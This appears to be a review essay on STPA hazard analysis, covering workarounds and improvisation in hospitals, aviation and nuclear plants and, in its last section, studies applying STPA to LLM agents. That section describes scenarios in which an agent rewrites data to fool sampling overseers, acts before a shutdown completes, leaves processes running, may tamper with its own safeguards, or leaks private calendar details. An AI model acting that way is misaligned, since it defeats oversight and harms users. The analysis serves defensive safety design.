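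The templates can also uncover actions missing from another controller's list of control actions. In one scenario, a doctor finds that a patient's home test was wrong but doesn't report it, because reporting isn't required and the doctor knows too little about the device. Reporting a faulty test isn't one of the care provider's two control actions, but an analyst can still find the omission by asking why the FDA is late, much as Stoll found the Remote Pilot's false reassurance by asking why the Safety Pilot did nothing.

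The comparison is a weak test of the method because the second analysis could build on the first, and Harrington says it was not a rigorous validation. She also warns that the templates sometimes repeat one another and that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming. Applying all 113 templates to the FDA's 23 UCAs would give 2,599 prompts, and the FDA is only one of seven types of controller. She suggests a tool that selects the relevant templates, for example by including those about shared responsibilities only when two controllers share an action.

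### Prescribing Vioxx

The history of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how hard it can be for a clinician to judge an action whose danger depends on context. The FDA approved the drug in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 on suspicion that long-term use at high doses increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Leveson reports a STAMP-based analysis of the case by Couturier, who first checked who was responsible for each safety requirement, as in the NASA analysis.

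In the Vioxx case, there were no obvious gaps in responsibility. The FDA, the drug companies and physicians were all responsible for watching for harmful effects, yet the drug stayed on the market for more than five years. Mapping responsibilities, which worked well for the ITA, can reveal tasks that nobody was assigned, but not whether the people assigned a task have the means or motive to do it. In 2003 Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion, 11 percent of Merck's revenue, and physicians lacked drug information that was independent of the companies.

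A UCA table could easily include "physician prescribes a drug whose risks to the patient outweigh its benefits". This entry would cover Vioxx without naming it, whether or not the physician knew about the danger. But a physician prescribing Vioxx, an approved painkiller, to an arthritis patient had no good way to tell that the prescription was unsafe.

Couturier therefore modelled what influenced prescribing, using system dynamics, a method for representing feedback and delays. In one loop, prescriptions increase the company's earnings, which pay for marketing that leads to more prescriptions. In the other, prescriptions lead to side effects, and reports of these discourage doctors from prescribing the drug. The second loop should limit the first, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time the severe side effects became known. Getting reliable information about side effects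 to doctors sooner is a remedy that follows from the model but not from the UCA alone.

A broadly labelled control action can cover very strange behaviour, as long as the behaviour has a familiar effect. Leveson reports accusations that Merck misreported trial results to the FDA, ghostwrote journal articles and paid publishers to create fake medical journals. Analysts listing control actions from a drug company's duties would probably include "report trial results", but it is hard to imagine them including "publish a fake journal". A broad action such as "inform physicians about the drug" would cover the journals, since one obvious UCA is that the information is misleading.

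### What "provide treatment" leaves to the clinician

The same breadth makes it harder to prevent a particular accident. In 2017 a nurse at a Tennessee hospital accidentally gave a patient vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. Harrington describes the case in her introduction, and her full table for medical practitioners has a UCA that would cover it, in which the practitioner provides treatment that does not match the patient's condition.

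But this UCA also covers a wrong diagnosis, which calls for different safeguards from a mix-up at a drug cabinet. The unit was understaffed, and the nurse was juggling urgent tasks, moved between departments and had less experience in radiology. These details would help a hospital prevent another such death, but they enter the analysis only when someone writes the scenarios. Harrington's templates would prompt analysts to consider staffing and experience. She deliberately left out quick, automatic actions, which she considers unimportant for decisions by managers and organisations. That is reasonable for the FDA, but it could be a serious omission when analysing a nurse reaching into a cabinet.

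Thomas's formal definition separates the control action from its context, which makes the trade-off easier to see. Analysts could name the drug in the control action, as in "nurse gives vecuronium to a patient who needs a sedative". Or they could keep the action broad and put the choice of treatment in the context, as in "nurse gives treatment when that treatment does not match the patient's condition". Both describe the accident, but analysts would have to think of vecuronium to write the first. The second covers any drug, including one that doesn't exist yet.

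To cover the broad version, a program that generates combinations would need only one more variable, "treatment matches condition", with the values yes and no. The resulting table would look as complete as the one for the train doors. But determining whether a treatment matches a condition takes medical knowledge, whereas a sensor can determine whether a train is moving. The person with that knowledge is often the clinician whose action the analysts are trying to make safe.

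Broad entries can also count good practice as unsafe. Harrington's main text lists six UCAs for "provide treatment", and her full table adds another, treating a patient before identifying the condition. But she also explains that physicians without a precise diagnosis sometimes try treatments to rule out possible causes, which is often helpful despite the risk of harm. A hospital that turned this UCA directly into a constraint would prohibit those trials and much of emergency medicine. The entry needs more context, such as whether the patient can safely wait for a diagnosis.

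Analysts can recover some detail by splitting a broad action wherever its parts need different safeguards. Taking a drug from a cabinet is a good candidate for a separate row, because a hospital can change the cabinet, the labels and the checks without deciding which treatment is best. Splitting helps less with the choice of treatment. The MIT group had already divided the chief engineer's authority into several actions, including approving waivers. Dividing waivers further by subsystem would have shown which specialists should review each one, but the specialists would still have had to decide whether the waiver was safe.

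## How workarounds and improvisation are treated

Giving "take a drug from the cabinet" its own row in the analysis helps only if nurses get their drugs that way. When the cabinet is slow or locked, they may borrow a dose meant for another patient. This is a workaround, which means getting a task done in a way other than the prescribed one, usually to get past an obstacle. Improvisation means devising an action on the spot because no procedure covers the situation.

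None of STPA's four steps directly covers workarounds or improvisation, so analysts have included them in other parts of the analysis. In STPA documents, a workaround may appear as the result of someone else's late decision, as the cause of an unsafe control action, as a departure from instructions, or as a habit that has drifted over time. Leveson also describes improvisation as an ability that designers should protect.

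### Where analysts put a workaround

In the NASA analysis, a warrant holder who takes too long over waivers creates a risk because engineers may start to ignore the approval process or work around it. Leveson does not describe the workarounds and does not need to, since any of them would defeat the review. The obvious remedy is quicker approval. But the entry treats the engineers' behaviour only as a consequence of delay, so it gives analysts no reason to consider engineers who avoid a warrant holder who decides quickly because they expect a refusal.

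A rule can also produce a workaround without any delay. Harrington imagines hospital managers who require clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour, so that fewer are missed. To avoid a reprimand, clinicians may habitually mark results as acknowledged before they have properly evaluated them. The managers' records would then show that everyone was obeying the rule. One of her scenario templates covers cases where a controller issues a requirement without realising that people will meet it through an unsafe workaround.

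In other templates, the workaround is the cause of a UCA. In one, a controller who is supposed to verify information skips the check to save time because it rarely turns up an error. In another, a manager makes a decision that would be safe if people worked as documented, but they have found another way of working and haven't told anyone above them. This second template brings the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done into STPA. But when Harrington fills it in for the FDA, he writes only that unreported workarounds might make a late corrective action unsafe, so someone who knows the work would still have to identify the workarounds.

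Thomas's teaching slides from 2015 include, as one kind of unsafe control, a necessary action that the controller doesn't give or the recipient doesn't follow. In his example, the operator of a proton therapy machine, which treats tumours, gives the command to start, but the machine doesn't execute it properly because the right steering file failed to load. The category also seems well suited to people who ignore instructions. Harrington has a more useful scenario for people, in which an instruction is safe but too difficult or time-consuming to follow every time. This scenario leads analysts to examine the instruction before they blame the person.

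Some workarounds develop gradually. Leveson's example of a door around a high-energy power source includes a light that warns operators not to open it. She expects that operators might eventually find a way to bypass this feature if it slows them down or they don't understand its purpose. Harrington's templates suggest that such drift continues because when someone cuts a safety margin and nothing bad happens, this encourages a further cut. She writes that an accident is often the only signal that people have changed a process too much. Analysts can record the drift as a change in the control algorithm, but somebody has to watch the work to find out how far it has gone.

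Where analysts place a workaround in a hazard analysis affects what they recommend. Suppose nurses must scan a patient's wristband before giving a drug. Some wristbands are too creased to scan, so the nurses keep copies of the barcodes on the medicine cart and scan those instead. The scanner can then confirm that the drug matches the barcode, but not that the nurse is with the right patient.

| How analysts treat the copied barcodes | What they would ask | A likely remedy |
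|---|---|---|
| Result of someone else's late action | Do new wristbands take too long to arrive? | Print wristbands on the ward |
| Cause of a UCA | Why did the nurse believe this was the right patient? | Make the scanner reject copies |
| Instruction not followed | Can nurses scan every patient's wristband? | Use more durable wristbands |
| Drift | Did nurses first use copies only for damaged wristbands? | Watch how nurses scan |
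| Ability to protect | How can a nurse give an urgent drug if scanning fails? | Add an emergency option that records the missing scan |

Making the scanner reject copies would be a poor choice on its own, because nurses would still have creased wristbands and might invent a worse workaround.

An STPA based on the hospital's procedures would probably list scanning the wristband, scanning the drug and giving the drug, but not scanning a copy of the wristband's barcode. It would still include a nurse giving a drug to the wrong patient. In the fourth step, analysts would ask how the scanner could confirm the patient's identity when the nurse has the wrong patient. They might think of copied barcodes, or only of two patients with swapped wristbands.

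### Room to improvise

Leveson's advice on designing for human controllers is much more favourable to people who depart from the plan. She wants designers to give operators freedom in how they do a task, partly to reduce monotony and partly because a physical failure may make the usual method impossible. She writes that operators have prevented many accidents by jury-rigging a device or improvising a procedure.

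She thinks mistakes and inventions come from the same ability. People form a hypothesis about a problem and test it, and sometimes the hypothesis is wrong. If designers could eliminate every such mistake, they would also eliminate the need for a human controller.

Giving operators latitude is much safer when they can recover from a failed attempt. Leveson cites Rasmussen's suggestion that human error is often an unsuccessful experiment in an "unkind" environment, where people can't correct the effects before they become unacceptable. Designers can make the environment kinder without a complete list of what operators might try. They can show operators the effects of their actions, provide commands that reverse those actions, and divide a critical operation into steps so that operators can stop between them.

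Safeguards against error can also prevent people from dealing with an emergency. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software did not detect that the plane was on the ground, partly because the wheels were hydroplaning on the wet runway. The software prevented the pilots from activating the braking system until it was too late to avoid hitting an embankment at the end of the runway. The software's designers had included this protection to stop the thrust reversers from deploying in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier accident.

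In STPA, using reverse thrust in flight would be one unsafe control action (UCA), and not using it after landing on a short or wet runway would be another. Together, they show that safety depends on how the software decides whether the aircraft has landed, and that the pilots may need a way to overrule it.

Designers can sometimes add official support for an unofficial use. In another scenario from the Thomas slides, engineers ask the operator of the proton therapy machine to turn on the beam outside a treatment, perhaps to troubleshoot. The operator starts a treatment by mistake, and the machine records a dose that no patient received. The proposed solution is a separate mode for tests and experiments. This is better than forbidding the engineers to ask, since they will probably need the beam again. But the designers could add the mode only because someone had thought of the request.

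### An improvised decision over Iraq

Accident investigators start with what people did, so they don't have to predict improvised actions. Leveson uses STAMP to analyse a 1994 accident in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had ignored their rules of engagement and made their own decision based on inadequate information.

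The wider control structure had also left gaps in who was watching the helicopters. One operator on an airborne radar aircraft was responsible for tracking traffic inside the no-fly zone and another for traffic outside it, but they were confused about who was responsible for aircraft near the boundary. Stricter discipline among the fighter pilots, which an investigator might recommend, would not have resolved that confusion.

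Supporters of a theory about high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, argue that these organisations stay safe by letting front-line staff use their own judgement. They point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Leveson replies that the sailor can only decide to abort, and that going around for another attempt is almost always safe there because few other aircraft are nearby. At a busy city airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway.

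Her comparison suggests a way to assess improvisation without predicting it. Analysts can ask whether a person who is unsure what to do can reach a safe state with the information they have and without relying on anyone else. The sailor usually can. The fighter pilots could have held their fire, although that would have been dangerous if the helicopters had been hostile. A physician with a very ill patient may have no safe option, since withholding treatment can be as harmful as giving the wrong treatment.

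Investigators also have to be careful about how much of an accident they attribute to a workaround. Leveson notes that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear plants, and that their changes usually look rational given their workload and time pressure. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. To judge whether the practice contributed to the accident, they would need to know how often it had been used without one.

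### Extraneous actions in nuclear plants

Nuclear safety analysts encountered the same problem in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to perform their tasks correctly. *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis* (Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues, 1997) reports on a group of French, German and Dutch specialists who thought existing methods neglected actions nobody required. Other analysts called these "extraneous actions" or included them among "errors of commission", a broader term for performing a task incorrectly. The group found that term too general. For example, an operator who starts pump A instead of pump B has omitted one action and added another.

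The risk studies of the time mostly examined whether operators would perform a required task. In an example from a standard handbook, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to recirculated water within two minutes of an alarm, about half an hour after a large leak. The analysis covered failure to switch in time but, as Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues point out, not the effects of switching too early or in an accident that did not call for it. STPA clearly improves on this because its table prompts analysts to consider both cases for every listed command.

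The group collected nine cases of unrequired actions at nuclear plants. The last column below is a rough judgement of whether listing the plant's ordinary controls would have given analysts a row for the action.

| Plant and year | What the staff did | On a list of ordinary controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Obrigheim, 1972 | Touched a drain valve control by accident | Yes |
| Obrigheim, 1972 | Bridged a limit switch to get the valve closed | Only if the list includes overriding safeguards |
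| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Used a burning candle to check the sealing of a cable shaft | No |
| Brunsbüttel, 1978 | Blocked the automatic shutdown while looking for a steam leak | Only if the list includes overriding safeguards |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Switched off the high-pressure injection pumps | Yes |
| Oyster Creek, 1979 | Closed two more valves than necessary | Yes |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | Started the auxiliary feedwater pumps by hand | Yes |
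| Philippsburg, 1987 | Disconnected all the emergency generators from their automatic start at once | Only if the list includes overriding safeguards |
| Biblis, 1987 | Opened a test pipe to try to force a stuck valve shut | Yes |

Five of the nine actions used ordinary valves and pumps, and three disabled or bypassed a safeguard. The ninth, which involved a candle, had nothing to do with the plant's controls. A list of the equipment and every way to override it would therefore have included eight of the nine actions.

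If the group had worked from the procedure for the task in hand, it would have listed perhaps three of the nine actions, those involving the injection pumps, the extra valves and the feedwater pumps. It would have missed, for example, the drain valve at Obrigheim, which was not part of the job the staff were doing, and the test pipe at Biblis, which nobody needed to open. The group chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the proportions don't show how common each kind of action is. But they suggest that analysts should list what the equipment allows as well as what the procedures require.

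Listing the unsafe actions in an STPA table would not have been enough to prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched off the pumps while the reactor was losing coolant, which any analyst would recognise as unsafe. In both accidents, the hard part was understanding why trained staff would act unsafely.

Plant staff started a cable fire by using a candle to look for leaks. A widely used handbook on human error cites this as an example in conceding that "no one can predict unlikely extraneous acts by plant personnel". It still maintains that a skilled analyst with enough time could find most of the important tasks and errors. The plant's safety rules already prohibited using the candle, but the staff still needed a safe way to find leaks.

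At Obrigheim, an unrequired action helped. Staff bridged the limit switch, closed the valve and stopped the leak, as Leveson would hope. The group still counts this as unrequired because the automatic safety injection would have been enough. That judgement is fair in hindsight, but the staff could not have been sure the injection would be enough, and a general ban on bypassing switches would have ruled out their solution.

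Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues think existing methods missed such actions because they modelled operators as people who react to signals about a prescribed task. They recommend studying real incidents and simulator sessions to learn how operators tend to think. The French utility EDF had already used simulator sessions this way. It found two unwarranted actions, one of them shutting off safety injection after a loss of coolant, and included both in a risk study.

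Analysts can also discover actions they didn't anticipate by asking operators. In a risk study of a German research reactor, analysts assumed that after a loss of coolant the staff would first prepare a backup water supply. The operators told them that the staff would first silence the alarm and rescue anyone in the reactor hall. Both actions are understandable, but the analysts hadn't thought of them as part of the task.

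These specialists expected extraneous actions to become more important as automation increased, because operators would try to compensate for real or supposed limits of the machine. Leveson cites research by Sarter and Woods that seems to conflict with this. It found that most pilot errors in older cockpits were errors of commission, while errors of omission dominate in highly automated ones, often because pilots don't notice what the automation has done. The two claims are compatible, because the most common errors aren't necessarily the ones that create the most risk. Analysts of automated systems therefore have to look for both kinds of error.

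### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel also criticises the aim of conventional safety work, which is to make as few things as possible go wrong. He calls this approach Safety-I and contrasts it with Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right. Safety-II treats people as a resource that makes a system flexible, and treats variation in how they work as inevitable and useful. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he thinks analysts can examine technical problems fairly precisely but can't do the same for people, and still less for organisations.

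Applied to STPA, the objection is that analysts who start from prescribed commands and look for unsafe ones will overlook the everyday adjustments that make work succeed. Suppose an experienced nurse visits one patient more often than the schedule requires because something seems wrong. The extra visits don't lead to a hazard, so they won't appear in a table of unsafe control actions. If the hospital cuts staff and the visits stop, the analysis won't show the loss.

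In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects Hollnagel's comparison of Safety-I and Safety-II. She says that his account of Safety-I misrepresents safety engineering, and that Safety-II is more likely to reduce safety than improve it. One of her main objections is that Safety-II's goal of things "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can reliably meet its production targets while polluting its surroundings, so more things can go right without fewer going wrong. She argues that engineers should instead decide which losses are unacceptable and control the hazards that lead to them.

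*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) applies the argument to healthcare, where patients who receive the wrong medication do not always come to harm. A hospital would not learn how the mistakes happened by studying the cases that ended well, and a long run of good outcomes may make people overconfident. This is a strong argument against judging a workaround by its results. The next patient could get the wrong drug even if nurses had scanned copied barcodes a thousand times without harming anyone.

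The argument is weaker against studying how people normally work, which is different from counting successes. Hollnagel wants investigators to understand how things usually go right so that they can explain how things go wrong. Someone who watched nurses on an ordinary day could find the copied barcodes before they led to harm. A safety engineer would then need to connect the copies to a hazard, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, to see why they matter.

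Leveson and Hollnagel also agree on more than their labels suggest. Leveson accepts that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons, and wants designers to keep this variation from becoming hazardous. Hollnagel does not claim that conventional methods hold back progress.

Leveson and Hollnagel differ mainly over where to put the effort. Leveson argues that people often adapt in the wrong ways, so designers have to create conditions that encourage good adaptation. She also accuses Hollnagel of neglecting technology. He gives dynamically unstable fighter aircraft as an example of systems that "we" cannot control, but computers control them well.

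*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticises Safety-II and related approaches such as resilience engineering. In the blog post *safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020), an admirer of Leveson contrasts her perspective with that of many resilience engineers. As the blogger understands her view, the design should ensure safety, so accidents always result from design errors.

On that view, designers are responsible when a workaround ends badly. This protects operators from unfair blame but doesn't help designers foresee the workaround. Leveson writes that modern systems have too many possible states to test and that "unknown unknowns" are increasing. She offers this as a reason for better design methods, but it is also a reason to expect that operators will sometimes face situations no designer considered.

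### Modelling functions instead of commands

Hollnagel has his own modelling method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel* mentions that Leveson disputes this too. FRAM analysts describe an activity as a set of functions, which are things that people or machines have to do. For each function they record six aspects: its input, output, what must be true beforehand, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. They then consider how each function's output normally varies, and whether ordinary variations in several functions could combine to cause trouble.

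The candle at Browns Ferry shows how the two methods might differ. An STPA analyst could start with the hazard of a fire near the plant's cables and write a constraint banning ignition sources there. This would rule out candles, matches and blowtorches without anyone having to name them. However, the rules already prohibited the candle, so the analyst would also have to work out why someone might break them.

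A FRAM analyst would probably start with the function "find air leaks" and would have to record, under resources, what the staff use to detect moving air. If the analyst asked the staff and they answered honestly, the model would include the candle before it started a fire. But FRAM does not require analysts to define losses and hazards first, so the candle might look like a cheap and effective tool unless someone recognised that it was dangerous.

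The choice of method may matter less than whom the analysts talk to. If FRAM analysts fill in the six aspects from a manual, they will miss the candle too. An STPA analyst who spends a day with the maintenance staff may find it while drawing the control structure, much as Phillips and colleagues found that truck drivers used social media. FRAM's advantage is that its questions about resources and timing give analysts a reason to ask how people do the work, while STPA's is that analysts can use its hazards to decide which answers matter.

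### Surprises after the design is finished

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, makes a related objection from within systems engineering. He argues that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design, but real systems keep changing and people keep encountering situations nobody foresaw. The number of possible states also grows too quickly for engineers to check them all. A system with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so the four variables in Thomas's train door example give 16 states, and 20 variables give more than a million.

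One of his examples is a 2001 accident near Kandahar. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit restarted in its default mode, which replaced the target's coordinates with the unit's own. Changing a battery is routine maintenance, and few analysts would list it among the commands that direct an air strike. A UCA such as "the controller sends the coordinates of friendly troops as the target" would still cover the result, and the fourth step might lead analysts to ask why the coordinates were wrong.

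Harel proposes an extension in which engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its own rules and permitted transitions. The running system continually checks whether all its parts are following the same scenario. At Kandahar, this check might have revealed that the GPS unit was in navigation mode during an attack. If the system can't match the situation to any scenario, it switches to a safe mode that permits only conservative actions.

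This would catch some surprises that a table written during design would miss. But engineers would have to list the scenarios in advance, so they would have an incomplete list of situations instead of an incomplete list of actions. Harel also acknowledges that his extension makes the analysis considerably more complex.

The safe mode, like the sailor's power to abort a landing, works only if some conservative action is safe. An office service or a smart home device usually has such an action available. Bryce McCormick had none in his crippled DC-10, and a system that restricted him to pre-approved actions could have taken away his only means of control.

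## Hazard analyses that treat AI agents as controllers

An AI agent is easier to restrict to approved actions than a pilot is, because developers choose the tools through which the agent acts. Analysts of human work never had a complete list of possible actions, and whether a list of an agent's tools provides one depends on the tools. A tool that lists calendar events does a single thing, but one that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, can do almost anything the computer can.

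Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to the way AI systems operate and the way companies develop them. Four later studies name enough actions or controllers to compare with the analyses of pilots and clinicians. All four concern systems built on a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained to produce text:

- Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, examine an agent that searches chats for bomb threats.
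- *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) concerns an agent that manages a calendar.
- Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a coding agent inside a company that develops AI.
- *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a program that itself uses an LLM to draft STPA analyses.

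| Study | Controllers | Actions named for the AI | UCAs | What the analysts did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Human overseers | None, since the agent is in the controlled process | 4, all human | Wrote loss scenarios that include the agent's choices |
| Doshi and colleagues | No control structure | List events, update event, send email | No table | Turned two requirements into rules for tool calls |
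| Carlucci and colleagues | Safety team, software engineer, agent | Write code, execute shell commands | 22, of which 6 are the agent's | Grouped about 250 loss scenarios into 35 types |
| Tetteh and colleagues | LLM, validators, voting component, export gate, on-call engineer | Generate losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints | 96 to 144, depending on the LLM's instructions | Derived eight governance rules and tied each to code |

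### Which side of the loop

Barrett and colleagues note that an agent that takes orders from people and acts on something else can be a controller or a controlled process. They put their agent in the controlled process and leave AI controllers out of scope. In their example, an intelligence agency has access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. The AI agent flags conversations in which someone is planning a bombing. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and can change the terms the agent looks for or update the agent itself.

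All four UCAs belong to the overseers. They fail to modify an inadequate agent or take it out of service, do so too late, update it needlessly, or return it to use in the mistaken belief that it is safe. The hazard is an unidentified bombing threat, which arises most directly when the agent doesn't flag one. The list of UCAs omits this failure, but the loss scenarios include it. An agent trained to value privacy may leave a conversation unflagged to avoid identifying the people in it. Or the agent may discover patterns that predict attacks better than the overseers' search terms. The overseers then notice that it is ignoring their terms and correct what they take to be an error, which makes a missed attack more likely.

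Leveson and Thomas treat a flight crew this way when air traffic control is the controller. Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to the chat agent by asking how the overseers' feedback might be false. They found a scenario in which the agent alters the text of a conversation so that its flagging decision looks correct to the overseers who sample the conversation. A table of the agent's commands would probably have missed this action, because a row for "flag a conversation" would not have led analysts to consider rewriting one.

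The disadvantage is that nobody applies STPA's four questions to the agent's actions. A row for "flag a conversation" would have prompted analysts to ask whether the agent might flag a plot too late for anyone to stop it.

Carlucci and colleagues avoid this by putting the agent in the middle of the diagram. Above it, a safety team can stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. A software engineer can also stop it, give it instructions by chat, and change its permissions. The company's codebase is below the agent, which acts on it by writing code and running shell commands. The analysis therefore includes rows for the agent's own actions and scenarios in which it does not respond as people intend. In one, the agent detects that someone is about to shut it down and acts quickly before the shutdown is complete. In another, processes that the agent started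 keep running after it has stopped. This middle position is the better choice for an agent with tools, since it adds only a few rows to the table.

Analysts can also treat data scientists, one level higher, as the controllers. If the data scientists modify a model that calls APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), "modify the model" is a single control action, and every later API call is behaviour of the controlled process. A UCA might be that the data scientists release a modified model without testing its calls again. This analysis would help a company decide what to test, but not which calls to block while the agent is running.

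### From a leaked appointment to an enforced rule

Doshi and colleagues start with one hazard and derive a rule that software can enforce. Their agent resolves scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits the calendar, using three tools that list events, update an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. There was no attacker, and the email tool worked as intended.

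The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is late notice of a change. The analysts ask which behaviour could lead to each loss and decide which losses are important enough to address. They then write two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details and no private information, such as the reason for a change, unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

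There is no control structure or UCA table between the losses and the requirements. The two requirements still match familiar STPA questions, because one concerns an email the agent should not send in that form, and the other concerns an email it sends late or not at all.

An LLM might misinterpret either requirement, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into specifications for tool calls:

- The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude whatever is private to its recipient.
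- After each update, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply four kinds of rule. It would block private data from going into an email, require the notifications after an update, allow the first notification to each attendee without asking the user, and ask the user to confirm before an email includes private information.

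An email can contain any sentence, as can the Safety Pilot's radio messages in the solar aircraft analysis. But the privacy rule depends on where information came from, so the software can apply it without interpreting the sentence. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its details must stay out of his email even if the LLM does not classify them as sensitive. This handles open content much better than asking a reviewer whether an email is "appropriate".

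However, the specification names only the email tool. The agent could also use the update tool to write the reason for the change into the description of Bob's meeting, where he would probably see it in his calendar. Doshi and colleagues' proposal to label every tool with its capabilities could close this gap, because a rule could then keep private data out of any tool that writes where outsiders can read. Since the rule describes an effect rather than a particular tool, it would also cover tools that developers add later, provided that someone labels them correctly.

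Rules can also conflict. One conservative option in the study is to block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find the clash, it can't then send the notifications that the second specification requires. Thomas's check for conflicts would expose this conflict.

Doshi and colleagues limit the approach to agents with a narrow task because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. This limit keeps much of the open-endedness out of the agent's design.

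### When the tool is a shell

A coding agent is hard to narrow in this way because it needs a shell to do its job. Carlucci and colleagues list six UCAs for it. The agent:

- does not write code when the engineer has given a valid instruction
- writes code with security vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content
- starts writing before it has the complete specification
- writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task or told it to stop
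- does not run shell commands that the task requires
- runs shell commands that exceed the scope of the task

"Execute shell commands" is as broad as "provide treatment" in Harrington's analysis of physicians. The last UCA handles this breadth much as hers did, by comparing the action with something outside it, here the task. It therefore covers commands that nobody foresaw, but not harmful commands within the task's scope. If an engineer asks the agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes the only backup, it has arguably stayed within scope. Another row based on effect, such as "runs a command that destroys data nobody can restore", would cover this case.

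The cells for the timing and duration of shell commands are empty, and the duration column is empty for all seven control actions in the study, including those of the engineer and the safety team. Yet a shell command can run for hours, and an agent can abandon a series of commands halfway. In one of the study's own loss scenarios, someone stops the agent between the destructive and constructive parts of an operation, leaving the system corrupted. The agent could cause the same damage by giving up at that point, but the table has no row for it. Harrington's entries for audits had a similar gap.

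The study's general constraints protect against unlisted commands better than the table does. One hazard is that an agent has more permissions than its task requires, and the corresponding constraint limits it to the minimum it needs. If an agent has no access to the customer database, nobody has to list the ways it could damage the data. This works like the power cut-off on the door in Leveson's example. It has a similar weakness, because the agents in the study's scenario can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to modify it.

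### A slot for every listed action

Tetteh and colleagues automate the UCA table. An LLM proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates a slot for each combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the LLM must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. This "completeness by construction" keeps the LLM from skipping a combination, but like Thomas's program for the train doors, it covers only the control actions on the list.

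It is also unhelpfully stricter than the ordinary method. Leveson and Thomas found 13 UCAs for the Autobrake command, but a limit of one UCA per slot would allow at most four.

The amount of detail varies greatly with the LLM. When five models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system, the average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 to 183. At four slots per action, an analysis with 183 UCAs must list at least 46 actions, while one with 45 might list as few as 12. The totals don't show whether the model with the fewest UCAs listed fewer actions or marked more slots inapplicable. Either way, an engineer would see a table with every slot filled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which treats the usefulness of STAMP for AI systems as an open question, warns that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake a pass for proof of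 safety.

Filling in the table is only the first step. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. An LLM can write these quickly, but engineers still have to judge them. Carlucci and colleagues used an LLM to write about 250 scenarios for seven control actions and found them too specific to be useful. They had another copy of the LLM sort the scenarios into the 35 types.

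Tetteh and colleagues also analysed their own program, with an on-call engineer among the controllers. They name the control actions by task, such as generating hazards, flagging errors, overriding the export gate and distributing the report, and ask the same four questions about the engineer as about the LLM. One hazard they found is that someone emails a report that still contains errors. The export gate therefore blocks the PDF and the email until the errors are gone or the engineer overrides it with a written justification, which the program records.

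The LLM has few ways to bypass this gate. It is barely an agent, since it writes text into slots and does not send anything itself. The method treats the engineer and the LLM alike as controllers, but the engineer could easily bypass the gate through an obvious action the analysis does not list: attaching an ungated copy of the report to an ordinary email. The program always saves such a copy, in a simpler format, so that the engineer can find and repair the errors.

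### Explanations taken from human work

Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA needed little adaptation for an AI agent. They use Thomas's four classes of loss scenario, and many of their 35 types would apply equally well to a hospital or NASA, including slow procedures, conflicting incentives and warning signs that people stop noticing. Barrett and colleagues take their causes from the control loop diagrams in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and justify choosing STPA partly by its record with systems that include people. Neither group bases its account of the agent on France's or Thornberry's model of a human controller. Doshi and colleagues instead arrived at their rules through methods that security engineers use to track data inside software.

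The coding agent's workarounds appear in the fourth step, as human workarounds often do. In one type of scenario, the agent finds a way around a restriction and may defeat a safety control. Carlucci and colleagues link this to two UCAs: the engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate, and the agent does not run a necessary command. They don't link it to the agent running commands beyond the scope of its task, although many workarounds would take that form. Adding this link would trace the workaround back to the row where analysts could write a constraint against it.

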